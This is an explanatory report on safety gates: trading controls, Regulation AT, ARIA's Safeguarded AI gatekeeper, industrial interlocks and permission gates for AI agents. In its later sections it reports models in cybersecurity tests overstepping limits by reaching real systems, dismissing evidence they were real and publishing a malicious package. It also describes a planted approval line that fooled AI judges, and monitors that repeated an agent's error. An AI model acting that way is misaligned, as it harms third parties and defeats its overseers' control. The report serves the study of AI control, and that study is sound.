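Britain kept the regulation's explicit list of requirements after leaving the EU, but the list did not prevent the Citigroup accident. A detailed list does not help much if nobody at the firm can tell whether the controls work. In August 2025 an FCA review of algorithmic trading controls at firms that trade for themselves found improvements since its earlier work, but some firms' annual self-assessments were incomplete, and some compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the traders.

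### Regulation AT

The Market Access Rule does not cover most futures. Their US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), estimated in 2015 that more than 70% of futures trading was automated. That November, its three commissioners voted unanimously to propose Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT).

Part of the proposal resembled the rules for shares. Trading firms, the clearing firms that guarantee their trades, and the exchanges would each have had to limit order size, price and message rates. Firms would also have had to test their algorithms and be able to cancel orders in an emergency.

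Two other parts would have expanded the regulator's powers. Firms that traded for themselves by algorithm, through a direct connection to an exchange, would have had to register with the CFTC even if they had no customers. Firms covered by the regulation would also have had to keep the source code of their trading programs and let the CFTC or the Justice Department inspect it without a subpoena.

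Timothy Massad, then the CFTC's chairman, argued that after a market disruption regulators might need the code to work out what had happened. The CFTC could already inspect a firm's other trading records, and an algorithm now made decisions that a trader would once have made and written down. He said the agency did not intend to collect code routinely and would keep it confidential. Registration would have brought in firms that traded heavily but that the CFTC did not directly supervise.

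Knight's accident somewhat supports this argument. Trade records could show that its router had bought and sold too much, but investigators could not explain why without knowing how the code had changed.

Trading firms replied that their code was their most valuable property. A leak could let rivals copy a strategy or trade against it, and critics pointed to security breaches at other government agencies. Some firms used software from outside suppliers and did not have the source code to hand over. Critics also objected to the checks themselves, because exchanges and clearing firms already had similar ones and detailed technical rules could soon be out of date.

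Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo, who had voted to publish the proposal, became the main opponent of the source code provision inside the agency. He objected mainly on due process grounds, because routine inspection would have let the agency obtain source code without a subpoena. If a firm refuses to obey a subpoena, the agency has to ask a court to enforce it, so a judge can consider whether the demand is justified.

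### Retreat and withdrawal

The CFTC issued a narrower version in November 2016. It reduced the levels of checks from three to two and applied only to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day. The agency would need a subpoena, or a "special call" approved by the commissioners, to see source code.

The special call would have stopped junior staff from demanding code on their own initiative, but the agency would still have approved its own demands. Giancarlo voted against the new version, which passed two to one.

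Massad left after the 2016 presidential election, and Giancarlo became acting chairman in January 2017. The CFTC never adopted the regulation. In June 2020, under another chairman, Heath Tarbert, it formally withdrew Regulation AT and proposed three principles for exchanges in its place, which it adopted that December. An exchange must:

- have rules for its traders that prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading;
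- put all electronic orders through its own pre-trade risk controls;
- promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

Supporters thought exchanges could adapt their controls faster than a regulator could rewrite detailed rules. Critics thought the principles required little that exchanges did not already do. An exchange earns fees from trading, which gives it a reason not to make its checks too strict, although it would lose business if its market became disorderly.

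Every electronic futures order still has to pass an exchange's checks. The CFTC dropped the registration requirement and the easier access to code, which would have expanded its powers and the information it could collect. It had combined these with fairly ordinary risk controls, and the dispute over code delayed the whole package.

### What stopped it

No court ruled on Regulation AT, but the possibility of going to a judge still mattered because it let opponents make a simple demand, that the CFTC get a subpoena. Europe had found a compromise over what regulators could request. Under its MiFID II law, they can ask a firm to describe its algorithms and their limits, which reveals less than the full code.

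The duty to publish the proposal and take comments gave trading firms time to organise and led the CFTC to narrow its plan within a year. A majority of commissioners still supported the 2016 version, so this process had not defeated the plan when the election changed who ran the agency. If Massad's side had kept its majority, the CFTC might well have adopted the narrower regulation, including the special call.

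The CFTC could also withdraw Regulation AT more easily because exchanges and clearing firms already checked futures orders. Without those checks, opponents would have found it harder to argue for doing nothing for three years.

The trading firms that opposed Regulation AT were also well funded and had a valuable secret to protect. Smaller extensions rarely attract that kind of opposition. FINRA made inadequate reviews for manipulation a finding without a public proposal or a commissioners' vote. A broker that disagreed would probably have had to contest the point in its examination or disciplinary case, at its own expense.

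## The AI gatekeeper in the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024 the British research funder ARIA began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to build a gatekeeper for AI systems. The gatekeeper would predict what an AI system's action would do in the world and allow the action only with a proof that the danger was small enough. By contrast, a broker's risk check compares an order with a stored number. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, wrote its founding thesis and was a lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes a wider family of such designs.

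Developers usually test an AI model by asking it a finite set of questions, or by having skilled people try to provoke unsafe answers. In ARIA's 2024 thesis, Dalrymple argued that passing these tests gives little assurance about prompts nobody tried. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee covering every plausible starting condition, even if there were infinitely many.

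### Model, specification and certificate

The design starts with a world model of the system to be controlled, such as a power grid with its lines, generators and demand. The model must also represent uncertainty, both about events with known odds and about possible events to which nobody can assign a probability.

The safety specification then sets a requirement in terms of the model, such as a maximum chance of overloading a line. The verifier must establish that the AI system meets this requirement.

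ARIA planned to adapt some existing AI models to help experts write the world model and specification, others to search for proofs, and others to act as controllers. The controllers would be trained so that their behaviour was easy to verify.

A successful proof search produces a certificate, a record of the proof that a simple program can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts such a checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a faulty proof fails the check. But the checker doesn't test the world model or the specification, so people have to audit both.

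Some guarantees in these proposals are estimates rather than proved limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes estimates that would become correct with unlimited computing time, but counts them as strong guarantees only if the possible error after a finite run is known. ARIA's revised 2024 thesis was more lenient, and accepted some estimates whose possible error was unknown if developers also searched for the worst cases.

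### A worked example on one power line

ARIA listed real-time control of electricity supply as a possible application. The figures in this example are invented.

A line can carry 100 megawatts (MW). Every five minutes an AI controller proposes how much power each generator and battery should supply. The world model predicts the flow on the line, and assumes that its errors are no more spread out than a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 MW. The specification allows one overload in ten years on average. A year has 105,120 five-minute periods, so the limit for each action is

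0.1 / 105,120 = about 1 in a million

For errors of this kind, a standard result in probability gives

P(overload) ≤ exp(−m² / 2σ²)

where m is the margin between the predicted flow and the line's capacity, and σ is the standard deviation.

| Predicted flow | Margin | Proved upper bound on overload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 MW | 12 MW | 0.015 in a million | Pass |
| 90 MW | 10 MW | 3.7 in a million | Fail |
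| 92 MW | 8 MW | 335 in a million | Fail |

The 90 MW case may be a false refusal. If the errors follow the bell curve exactly, the true chance of overload is about 0.3 in a million, which is within the limit. The gate refuses the action because the proved bound is higher than the true chance. If a better proof gave a tight enough bound, the gate would allow the action under the same limit.

The specification also covers only overload, so the gate would let the controller reduce the flow by cutting off a town. Dalrymple's thesis suggests a broader kind of specification, which limits the chance that someone suffers harm they would have escaped if the AI had done nothing. That would cover the blackout, but the world model would then need to predict who gets hurt in a power cut. Somebody would also have to define what "doing nothing" means for a system that is supposed to balance a grid.

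### The monitor and the backup controller

If the action passes, it goes to the grid. If it fails, the grid still needs instructions within minutes, so the design can't rely on refusal alone. Dalrymple's thesis calls for a backup policy that takes over when the main controller's action can't be verified. The backup performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of conditions. In the example, the backup might run more expensive generators to keep the predicted flow at 80 MW. The flow would then stay within the limit even if the standard deviation rose from 2 MW to 3.8 MW.

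If one proof can cover every situation a controller might meet, the design also allows developers to verify the controller once, before deployment, instead of checking a new proof for each action. Dalrymple still recommended monitoring the controller while it ran, in case the real world differed from the model.

Suppose households fit solar panels and the standard deviation rises to 3 MW, but nobody updates the grid model. The proof checker can't detect the change, so an action with a predicted flow of 88 MW still gets a valid certificate. With the true standard deviation, the bound would be 335 in a million, more than 300 times the limit.

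A monitor that compares predictions with measurements can detect that the model is out of date. If errors follow a bell curve, the old model implies that errors above 6 MW will occur less than once a day. With the solar panels, they would occur about 13 times a day. The monitor could hand control to the backup within a day or so, but until then the grid would run with too little margin.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a backup that can bring the system to a safe state, because switching off the main controller may not be safe by itself. Overall safety therefore depends on the monitor, the backup and the switch between them, and a proof about the main controller covers none of these.

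Another precaution is to approve the AI for a limited time. If the world model is wrong with a chance of at most ε at each step, behaviour that developers have proved safe in the model will be safe in reality over n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 10,000 and 288 steps a day, this gives a guarantee of 97% for one day but less than 0.01% for a year. A controller that needed new approval each morning would have a much more useful guarantee, if the morning check could find an error in the model.

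### What the gatekeeper's remit would be

The six questions about remit have fairly clear answers for a gatekeeper on one grid, but the 2024 design leaves several matters to whoever deploys it.

| Question | Grid gatekeeper | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions pass through the gate? | The AI controller's instructions to one grid | How many other AI systems must have gatekeepers |
| On what grounds may it intervene? | It has no valid proof that the risk of overload is below the limit | How broad a specification may become |
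| May it only refuse, or may it also act? | It refuses, and the backup controller acts | When the main controller gets control back |
| Who sets its limits? | Groups of stakeholders, after deliberation | Which institution runs the deliberation |
| Who can override it? | The operator, presumably | Whether anyone may send an action that failed |
| What information does it collect? | Measurements of the grid | What else a broader specification would require |

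ARIA gave the fourth question its own area of research. It funded social scientists to develop ways for affected groups to agree on acceptable risks and decide whether each new system should go into use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that outsiders can read and dispute a written specification, which they can't do with a model's training.

Each gatekeeper has a bounded remit because it serves one application and has a stated specification. It can't refuse an action on grounds outside that specification. Adding a new ground for refusal means rewriting the specification, and the certificates then have to meet the new version.

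But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties, like the overload rule, are at level 3. Level 7, the top of the scale, is a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context. A wider remit therefore ranks as safer. The ranking does not account for how much power a gate with a wider remit would have, or how anyone would correct it.

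### The hope for a gate that every powerful AI would pass through

Dalrymple's thesis called the gatekeeper workflow a potential "universal solution" for many valuable uses of AI. The programme would first demonstrate it in at least one narrow domain. Success there was meant to help build a worldwide scientific consensus that people could use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

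Dalrymple used game theory to argue that countries could rationally cooperate if developing safe AI took less than 15 years and captured more than 5% of unrestricted AI's potential value in the meantime. A country that restricts its AI loses money and may fall behind its rivals, so it has little reason to wait if safe AI will take decades and earn almost nothing. The thresholds came from a simplified model, and Dalrymple presented the theory as aspirational.

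ARIA's tools would also have let countries check certificates from each other's AI systems against internationally agreed norms. Each gatekeeper could still have had a narrow job, but the norms might have given them all the same additional grounds for refusal. Whoever wrote the norms would have gained a great deal of influence.

Dalrymple recognised part of this danger. A reliable method of making AI follow any specification would also work for one that ignored the people it affected, and could make deliberate misuse easier. ARIA planned to keep the machine-learning work in a secure organisation and have a diverse board decide what to release.

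### The change of plan

ARIA never funded that organisation's main research. It had planned to award £18 million to a non-profit, and paid for up to five teams to prepare full proposals. In November 2025 it cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. Dalrymple had also thought it more likely than not that no team would win. The £18 million went to the programme's tools for writing models and checking proofs.

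ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for uses such as energy networks, which would have tested the gatekeeper in physical systems. The programme was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. But ARIA explained that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. If anyone can use a powerful model directly, people can avoid the gatekeeper's restrictions.

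Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. The programme would now try to make society more resilient to AI, beginning with cybersecurity, because timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. In its call for proposals that month, ARIA argued that attackers have a structural advantage, since they need only one chain of weaknesses while defenders must secure every entry point.

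The new plan drops, at least for now, the idea that all powerful AI should pass through such gates, though not because ARIA thought the remit too broad. ARIA originally intended the tools for controlling physical systems, but now also wants them to verify software and hardware, make groups of AI agents auditable and handle knowledge that is less formal.

Ammann's thesis retains the gatekeeper's structure as one option for physical systems. A main controller, a monitor and a backup controller would work together, and the certificate would cover their combined behaviour. This would close the gap left by a proof about the main controller alone, but a proof covering all three would be harder.

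### What exists in December 2026

ARIA reports funded projects and a toolkit under construction, but no gatekeeper controlling a real system. It is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million and is still accepting proposals for more. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build.

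The project on containing AI agents is probably the closest to the original idea. Another candidate is a firewall proven to work correctly, which Dalrymple suggested in 2025 for power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet. A firewall is also a gate, but its rules concern which messages may pass, so it doesn't need to predict all their consequences.

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams that ARIA funded to study applications under the original design. ARIA let these projects finish. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. It is now testing AI tools with companies.

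The theory teams are trying to define the languages in which people and AI will write world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 11 of their projects as active and seven as closed. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so ARIA has about a year left to show what the tools can do.

### Whether anyone can model an open-ended setting

The main objection to the design is that a proof applies to a mathematical model, and some parts of the world may be too complicated to model well enough. Andrew Dickson made this objection in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification. Saxe (2026) makes a similar argument about software in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*. Specifications never perfectly express what people want from a program. Modern programs also interact with systems at other organisations that don't share their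 code, so Saxe thinks nobody can verify the whole without dangerous simplifications.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that specifications get harder to write as settings become more open-ended. Its example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on almost anything about the person and their circumstances, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, but a capable AI may find actions that satisfy the substitute and still cause harm, as when the controller avoids an overload by blacking out a town.

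Proponents reply first that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Where nobody can predict what people will do, the model can specify a range of possible behaviour, and the proof must hold for all of it. In the grid example, suppose a factory might draw up to 5 MW more through the line, and nobody knows how likely this is. The verifier must always allow for the full 5 MW, so the highest predicted flow it can approve falls from about 89.5 MW to 84.5 MW.

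This is a good solution for a power line, where the downside is some unused capacity. With a general-purpose assistant, people might use an answer in so many ways that the verifier might be unable to approve anything useful.

The second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI planning an attack needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a gatekeeper has to put a limit on everything that could go wrong. People might also be unable to understand the AI's predictions, and the design relies on people auditing the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that modelling human behaviour may require sacrificing either accuracy or clarity.

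Proponents also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and explicit assumptions are easier to challenge, but the resulting guarantee may still be too weak to be worth having. A precise figure such as "one in a million" may even lead people to trust a model more than they should.

Dalrymple's criteria for early applications excluded the hardest cases by requiring a system that scientists already broadly understood, could measure in detail and could predict in principle. These are sensible conditions for a first demonstration, but a successful grid controller would be little evidence that the method could work for an AI that gives advice, runs a company or does research. The objection is therefore much stronger against the universal gatekeeper than against a gatekeeper for one well-understood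 system.

### What AI proof-writing has changed

The amount of work verification takes was long another reason to doubt the design. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann gives the example of seL4, a small operating system core. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, a rate of roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, verifying a million lines would take nearly 3,000 person-years.

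AI has greatly reduced the effort this work takes. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, in which general-purpose models wrote code and proved it correct for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

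These results support Dalrymple's decision to stop funding specialised proof-writing models. They also weaken the argument that formal proofs are too expensive for anything except small, critical programs.

They are less informative about the modelling objection, because the AI in the benchmark started from specifications it had been given. The zlib property is unusually easy to write down, but it is still incomplete, because a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. Engineers would notice that omission at once, but a missing condition in a model of a national grid would be harder to spot.

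Ammann acknowledges that getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems "remains genuinely hard". AI can help by suggesting specifications or finding cases where two versions conflict. People still have to decide which version they meant, and this will become a larger share of the work as proofs become easier to produce.

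## Which conditions behind the older gates hold for AI agents

ARIA planned a gatekeeper that proves its decisions, but simpler gates already exist for restraining AI agents, which are systems that plan and act through software tools. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, lists permission gates on an agent's tools and sandboxes that confine what those tools can reach.

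Six conditions helped to keep the older gates narrow and useful:

- someone could list the guarded actions;
- the limit was a measurable quantity;
- refusing led to a safe state;
- the gate sensed the world independently of what it guarded;
- someone outside the gate set its limits;
- the guarded party did not adapt to the gate.

The older gates did not fully meet these conditions. For example, operators at Institute learned to bypass their interlocks, and a broker trading for itself sets its own limit. Whether an AI agent meets them depends on what it does and what tools it has.

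### Eleven interlocks around an AI operator

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes the closest AI counterpart to an industrial interlock. The researchers, at Imperial College London, simulated a chemical plant that turns isopropanol into acetone in a heated reactor and separates the products in a distillation column. Ordinary controllers keep temperatures, pressures and levels near their targets.

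A language model acts as the plant operator. It can change a controller's target within a set range, change the feed rate, start a standby pump, operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing.

Eleven interlocks take priority over the controllers and the agent. The agent cannot change their limits or switch them off. One interlock, for example, stops the feed and the heating and fully opens the cooling water when the column pressure reaches 1.35 bar. Six of the eleven shut down the plant.

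Vyas and Mercangöz built 20 scenarios from ten faults, including failed pumps, lost cooling, a leaking drum and a pressure sensor that reads low. Half the scenarios had one fault and half had two or three. Without an agent, 18 ended in a plant stop. They then tested four small language models as the operator, with five ways of checking the models' commands. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios still ended in a stop.

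| Check on the agent's commands | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the command is a permitted one | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same model | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 30-minute simulation of the result | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Written rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Written rules and simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Three of the models cut the number of stops from 18 to seven without further checks, and adding checks changed little for them. Llama, the smallest model, benefited most from the written rules, which required it to cite evidence from a trusted log and follow operating procedures. Vyas and Mercangöz could not tell whether the rules helped by blocking bad commands or by guiding the model towards better ones.

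Checks mattered more in a separate set of 100 runs, in which GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes. There were nine stops with no further check, 11 when the model reviewed its own commands, and five when either a simulation or written rules checked them.

Some interventions made things worse. When a drum was leaking, an unchecked agent lowered the target level, which drained the drum faster. The interlock stopped the plant about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened.

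The study measures how well agents avoid plant stops, and most of its design favours the interlocks. The interlocks read the simulation's true values, so their sensors could not fail. A stop usually means an interlock worked, but the totals also include any runs that ended in simulated damage or a numerical error, so they do not show how often the interlocks prevented harm. Vyas and Mercangöz chose the limits for the simulation without a formal hazard analysis and ran each combination of model, check and scenario only once.

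The simulated plant was also paused while the agent was thinking. When the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, an interlock stops the plant about seven minutes later. With the simulation check, Mistral took an average of 6.75 minutes to decide, so in a real plant it would probably have acted too late.

Few plants use language models this way. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, places them mainly in business systems. Plants more often use smaller predictive models near the equipment. CISA also warns that false alarms from AI could stop a plant needlessly or distract its operators into making mistakes.

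### Listing the guarded actions

The agent in the simulated plant has five commands, so its designers could decide in advance what each one may do. Agents can operate some real equipment in a similar way. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, previewed its Model Hardware Standard for laboratory and factory devices. Under the standard, an agent uses simple commands, such as reading or setting a temperature, and a reference file for each device lists the safety limits the software will enforce.

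The condition does not hold for an agent that can write and run programs on a computer with internet access. "Run a program" is one entry on a list, but the program could send an email, delete a database or attack someone else's server.

Lists also go out of date as companies give agents more access. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described it as routine to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier. A gate designed for last year's permissions may not cover what the agent can do now.

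Even a complete list of commands does not include all their effects. Lowering the drum's target level was permitted and within the allowed range, but it was harmful when the drum was leaking.

### Measuring the limit

In Ray's running example, an AI assistant sends emails and makes payments, and one rule caps how much it may pay each recipient in a day. A gate can enforce this cap exactly by adding each payment to a running total, as a broker's credit check does. Limits on a robot arm's speed and angles are equally clear. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives these limits as examples of what the Model Hardware Standard can store.

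Another of Ray's rules forbids the assistant from emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Checking the recipient against the list is easy, but applying the rule also requires judging whether the message contains personal information. A message about "the tall man at number 12" might identify someone to some readers but not to others.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a gate for physical movement that changes an unsafe command only as much as needed to make it safe and leaves a safe command unchanged. This limits how far the gate can substitute its own actions, but it works only if the gate's model of the machine is accurate enough. Nobody has a comparable formula for the smallest change that would make an email safe.

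### When the judgement of safety is uncertain

Ray proves that a gate can be both sound (letting nothing unsafe through) and transparent (never altering a compliant action) when it can determine with certainty every fact the rule depends on. The rule must also be one that an agent breaks at a definite moment, and the gate must be able to keep the records needed to recognise that moment. The payment cap qualifies because the gate can detect when the next payment would exceed it.

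A gate cannot reliably enforce a rule that every payment must eventually receive a confirmation, because it must allow or block the payment before anyone can know whether the confirmation will come. Allowing the payment may let the agent break the rule, and blocking it may stop a compliant payment.

When the judgement is uncertain, the gate generally has to accept some missed violations, some false refusals, or both. For any given rate of misses, the information available to the gate determines the lowest possible rate of false refusals.

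Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 emails and 20 of them would leak personal information. An AI judge rates the risk of each email, with these invented results:

| Judge's rating | Safe emails | Leaking emails |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 784 | 1 |
| Medium | 147 | 3 |
| High | 49 | 16 |

If the gate blocks only emails rated high, it refuses 49 safe emails and lets four leaks through. Blocking those rated medium as well reduces the leaks to one, but the gate then refuses 196 safe emails. The last leak has the same rating as 784 safe emails, so the only sure way to stop it is to block all 1,000 emails. A stricter threshold cannot separate that leak from the safe emails, but a better judge or more information about the emails might.

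Ray's experiments show how much a gate can interfere with an agent's work. In 949 runs without a gate, 45 attacks on an AI agent succeeded. A strict gate reduced this to four but blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. A lighter gate blocked only 12% of calls, but 30 attacks still succeeded.

It also takes many examples to establish that a judge rarely misses a violation. Ray tried to set thresholds that would keep the miss rate of each of 23 AI judges at or below 5%, but for every judge the resulting threshold blocked everything. The main reason was probably a lack of data. Ray had 35 unsafe examples and used half of them at a time, which is too few for this method to support a 5% limit even if a judge misses none.

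### Refusing and the safe state

If a gate blocks the assistant's email or payment, the user is usually no worse off than before. A late payment can be costly, but the user can normally check the blocked payment and resend it.

In the simulated plant, doing nothing is much less safe. If the agent's proposals keep failing the written rules, the system sends no new command, and 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a stop when no commands were sent. The gate that checks the agent therefore relies on the interlocks to bring the plant to a safe state. This is acceptable if the interlocks are reliable, but each false refusal can lead to a shutdown, which costs $20,000 in the study.

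In four scenarios the column lost most of its cooling, and none of the single commands Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated would have kept the plant within its limits. A combination of commands might have worked. If not, the agent's best option was to call for help or start a controlled shutdown.

### A test boundary that was not in force

Anthropic found in 2026 that some of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to find hidden information on a simulated network and were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor Irregular, which built the tests, knew about this until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

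Bayer's hazard analysts made a similar mistake at Institute when they assumed the interlocks would be working. Anthropic said checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem. Plants do the equivalent when they validate a trip before bringing in dangerous material.

Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September, after finding a fourth incident. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but now concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the most serious case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

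The company still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. A working network block could have done its job without judging what the model believed or intended. The sentence in the instructions could not replace that block because it described a barrier that did not exist.

In the fourth incident, a model attacked outside systems after it could not abort its task. Blocking its connections would have protected those systems, but the model also needed a permitted way to stop.

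### Independent sensing

The simulated plant shows why an interlock needs its own measurements. In one fault, the pressure sensor used by the ordinary controls reads 1.2 bar too low. If the controls are set to 3.0 bar, they let the real pressure rise towards 4.2 bar. The interlock reads the true pressure and opens the vents at 4.0 bar.

An AI judge often has to rely on information from the agent. Anthropic tested whether a new set of monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. They missed the malicious package incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitor repeated the agent's mistake, just as an alarm that relies on a stuck gauge repeats the gauge's error.

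Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, did better and reliably caught such behaviour. A network rule that checked only each connection's destination would have been even more independent, because the model's explanations would not have affected it.

Text from outside the agent can also mislead a judge. Ray added a short line to each item suggesting that an administrator had already approved it. The share of violations missed then rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 AI judges. That line would not affect a payment cap, because the gate checks only the amount, the recipient and the date.

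Using the same model as agent and judge is an obvious way to create shared failures. In the plant study, Llama had 15 stops instead of 13 when it reviewed its own commands, but GPT-5 nano did slightly better with self-review in one set of runs and worse in the other.

### Who sets the limits

A person who uses a payment assistant can set its daily cap and prevent the assistant from changing it. The person then controls the cap much as a broker controls a customer's credit limit, and neither the agent nor the gate sets it.

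The cybersecurity tests had no such limit. None of the instructions stated which systems the model could attack, so the model determined the scope itself. One model identified a company it had reached as real but treated it as part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

The Model Hardware Standard falls in between. According to Strands Agents, a software project adding support for the standard, devices declare their limits, interlocks and emergency stops, and agents stay within them by default. Users can write a device's safety information themselves or let an AI agent interview them about it. An interview may produce more complete information than a blank form. But if the agent suggests a limit and the user accepts it without checking, the AI has in effect set its own limit.

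European law may require an outside check for some machines. The Next Web reports that the EU's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, and that a notified body, which is independent of the manufacturer, will have to assess safety functions in machinery.

### Agents that respond to the gate

Petrol cannot change its route into the tank after a valve closes, and some AI-written programs are just as predictable. While testing the hardware standard, Claude learned by trial and error how to align a laser, then wrote a fixed script for the job. The script repeats the same procedure without any reasoning by the model, so engineers can test it against the device's limits before using it.

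An agent that is still reasoning can try something else when a gate refuses its action. Ray proves that tests without a gate cannot fully predict how the agent will perform with one. Two agents might behave identically until a gate blocks them, when one stops and the other proposes a new violation.

Ray also ran the same 389 tasks with and without gates. The lighter gate stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with it in place. The strict gate stopped 34, and five others succeeded only with it in place. A test that counted only the attacks each gate stopped would have made the lighter gate look much better than it was.

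Repeated attempts also weaken an uncertain judge. The plant study allows up to four proposals for each decision. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad proposals and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of four is

1 − 0.95⁴ = about 19%

Designers can reduce this risk by limiting retries, but some are useful. When the written rules rejected a command, the agent received an explanation and could correct a real mistake.

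### How far the comparison holds

One reason to copy the older gates is that an interlock's rules don't depend on how the agent works. The simulated plant's eleven limits were the same whichever model controlled it, just as a broker's credit check applies to both typed and automated orders. Flehmig and colleagues rely on a similar separation for the emergency shutdown in their hydrogen system.

Many harmful actions also have to pass through a narrow point, such as a payment system, a network connection or a motor, where a simple limit can stop an action that nobody predicted. People have always adapted to gates, so regulators already have some responses, such as giving the broker exclusive control of its checks and forbidding traders to split an order to get round a hard block.

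The first argument against the comparison concerns testing. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on how to check AI agents and similar systems. Conventional component testing relies on repeated tests giving much the same result, and on engineers being able to write down exact requirements and establish correctness before use. An agent may act differently from the same starting point, and its behaviour can change as its memory, tools and surroundings change. Only 14 of the papers were mainly about such changes over time.

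Mirto and colleagues still consider conventional tests necessary. Their objection is weaker when a level switch guards the agent, because engineers can test the switch separately, and stronger when the gate is itself a trained model. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 are not enough for such a model, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

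Agents can also cause harm through a series of permitted actions. In one scenario, the simulated plant could not vent hydrogen properly. An unchecked agent kept adjusting the feed rate and the pressure target, and after the original fault had ended, the plant stopped because a drum elsewhere in the process had run low. Engineers can study many of the possible command combinations when an agent has five commands, but not when it can write its own programs.

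An agent can even make a reliable interlock inadequate by triggering it too often. The trip on the petrol tank had a PFD of 0.005, and the company expected to need it once a century. If an AI system that scheduled deliveries filled the tank to the trip level once a year, the expected number of overflows would be

1 × 0.005 = 0.005 a year

or one every 200 years. That is 100 times the rate the company was prepared to tolerate, although the switch would be as reliable as before.

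An agent could also reduce the need for a trip, as most of the models did in the simulated plant. The company would have to measure how often its own agent triggered the switch, and do so again after each update.
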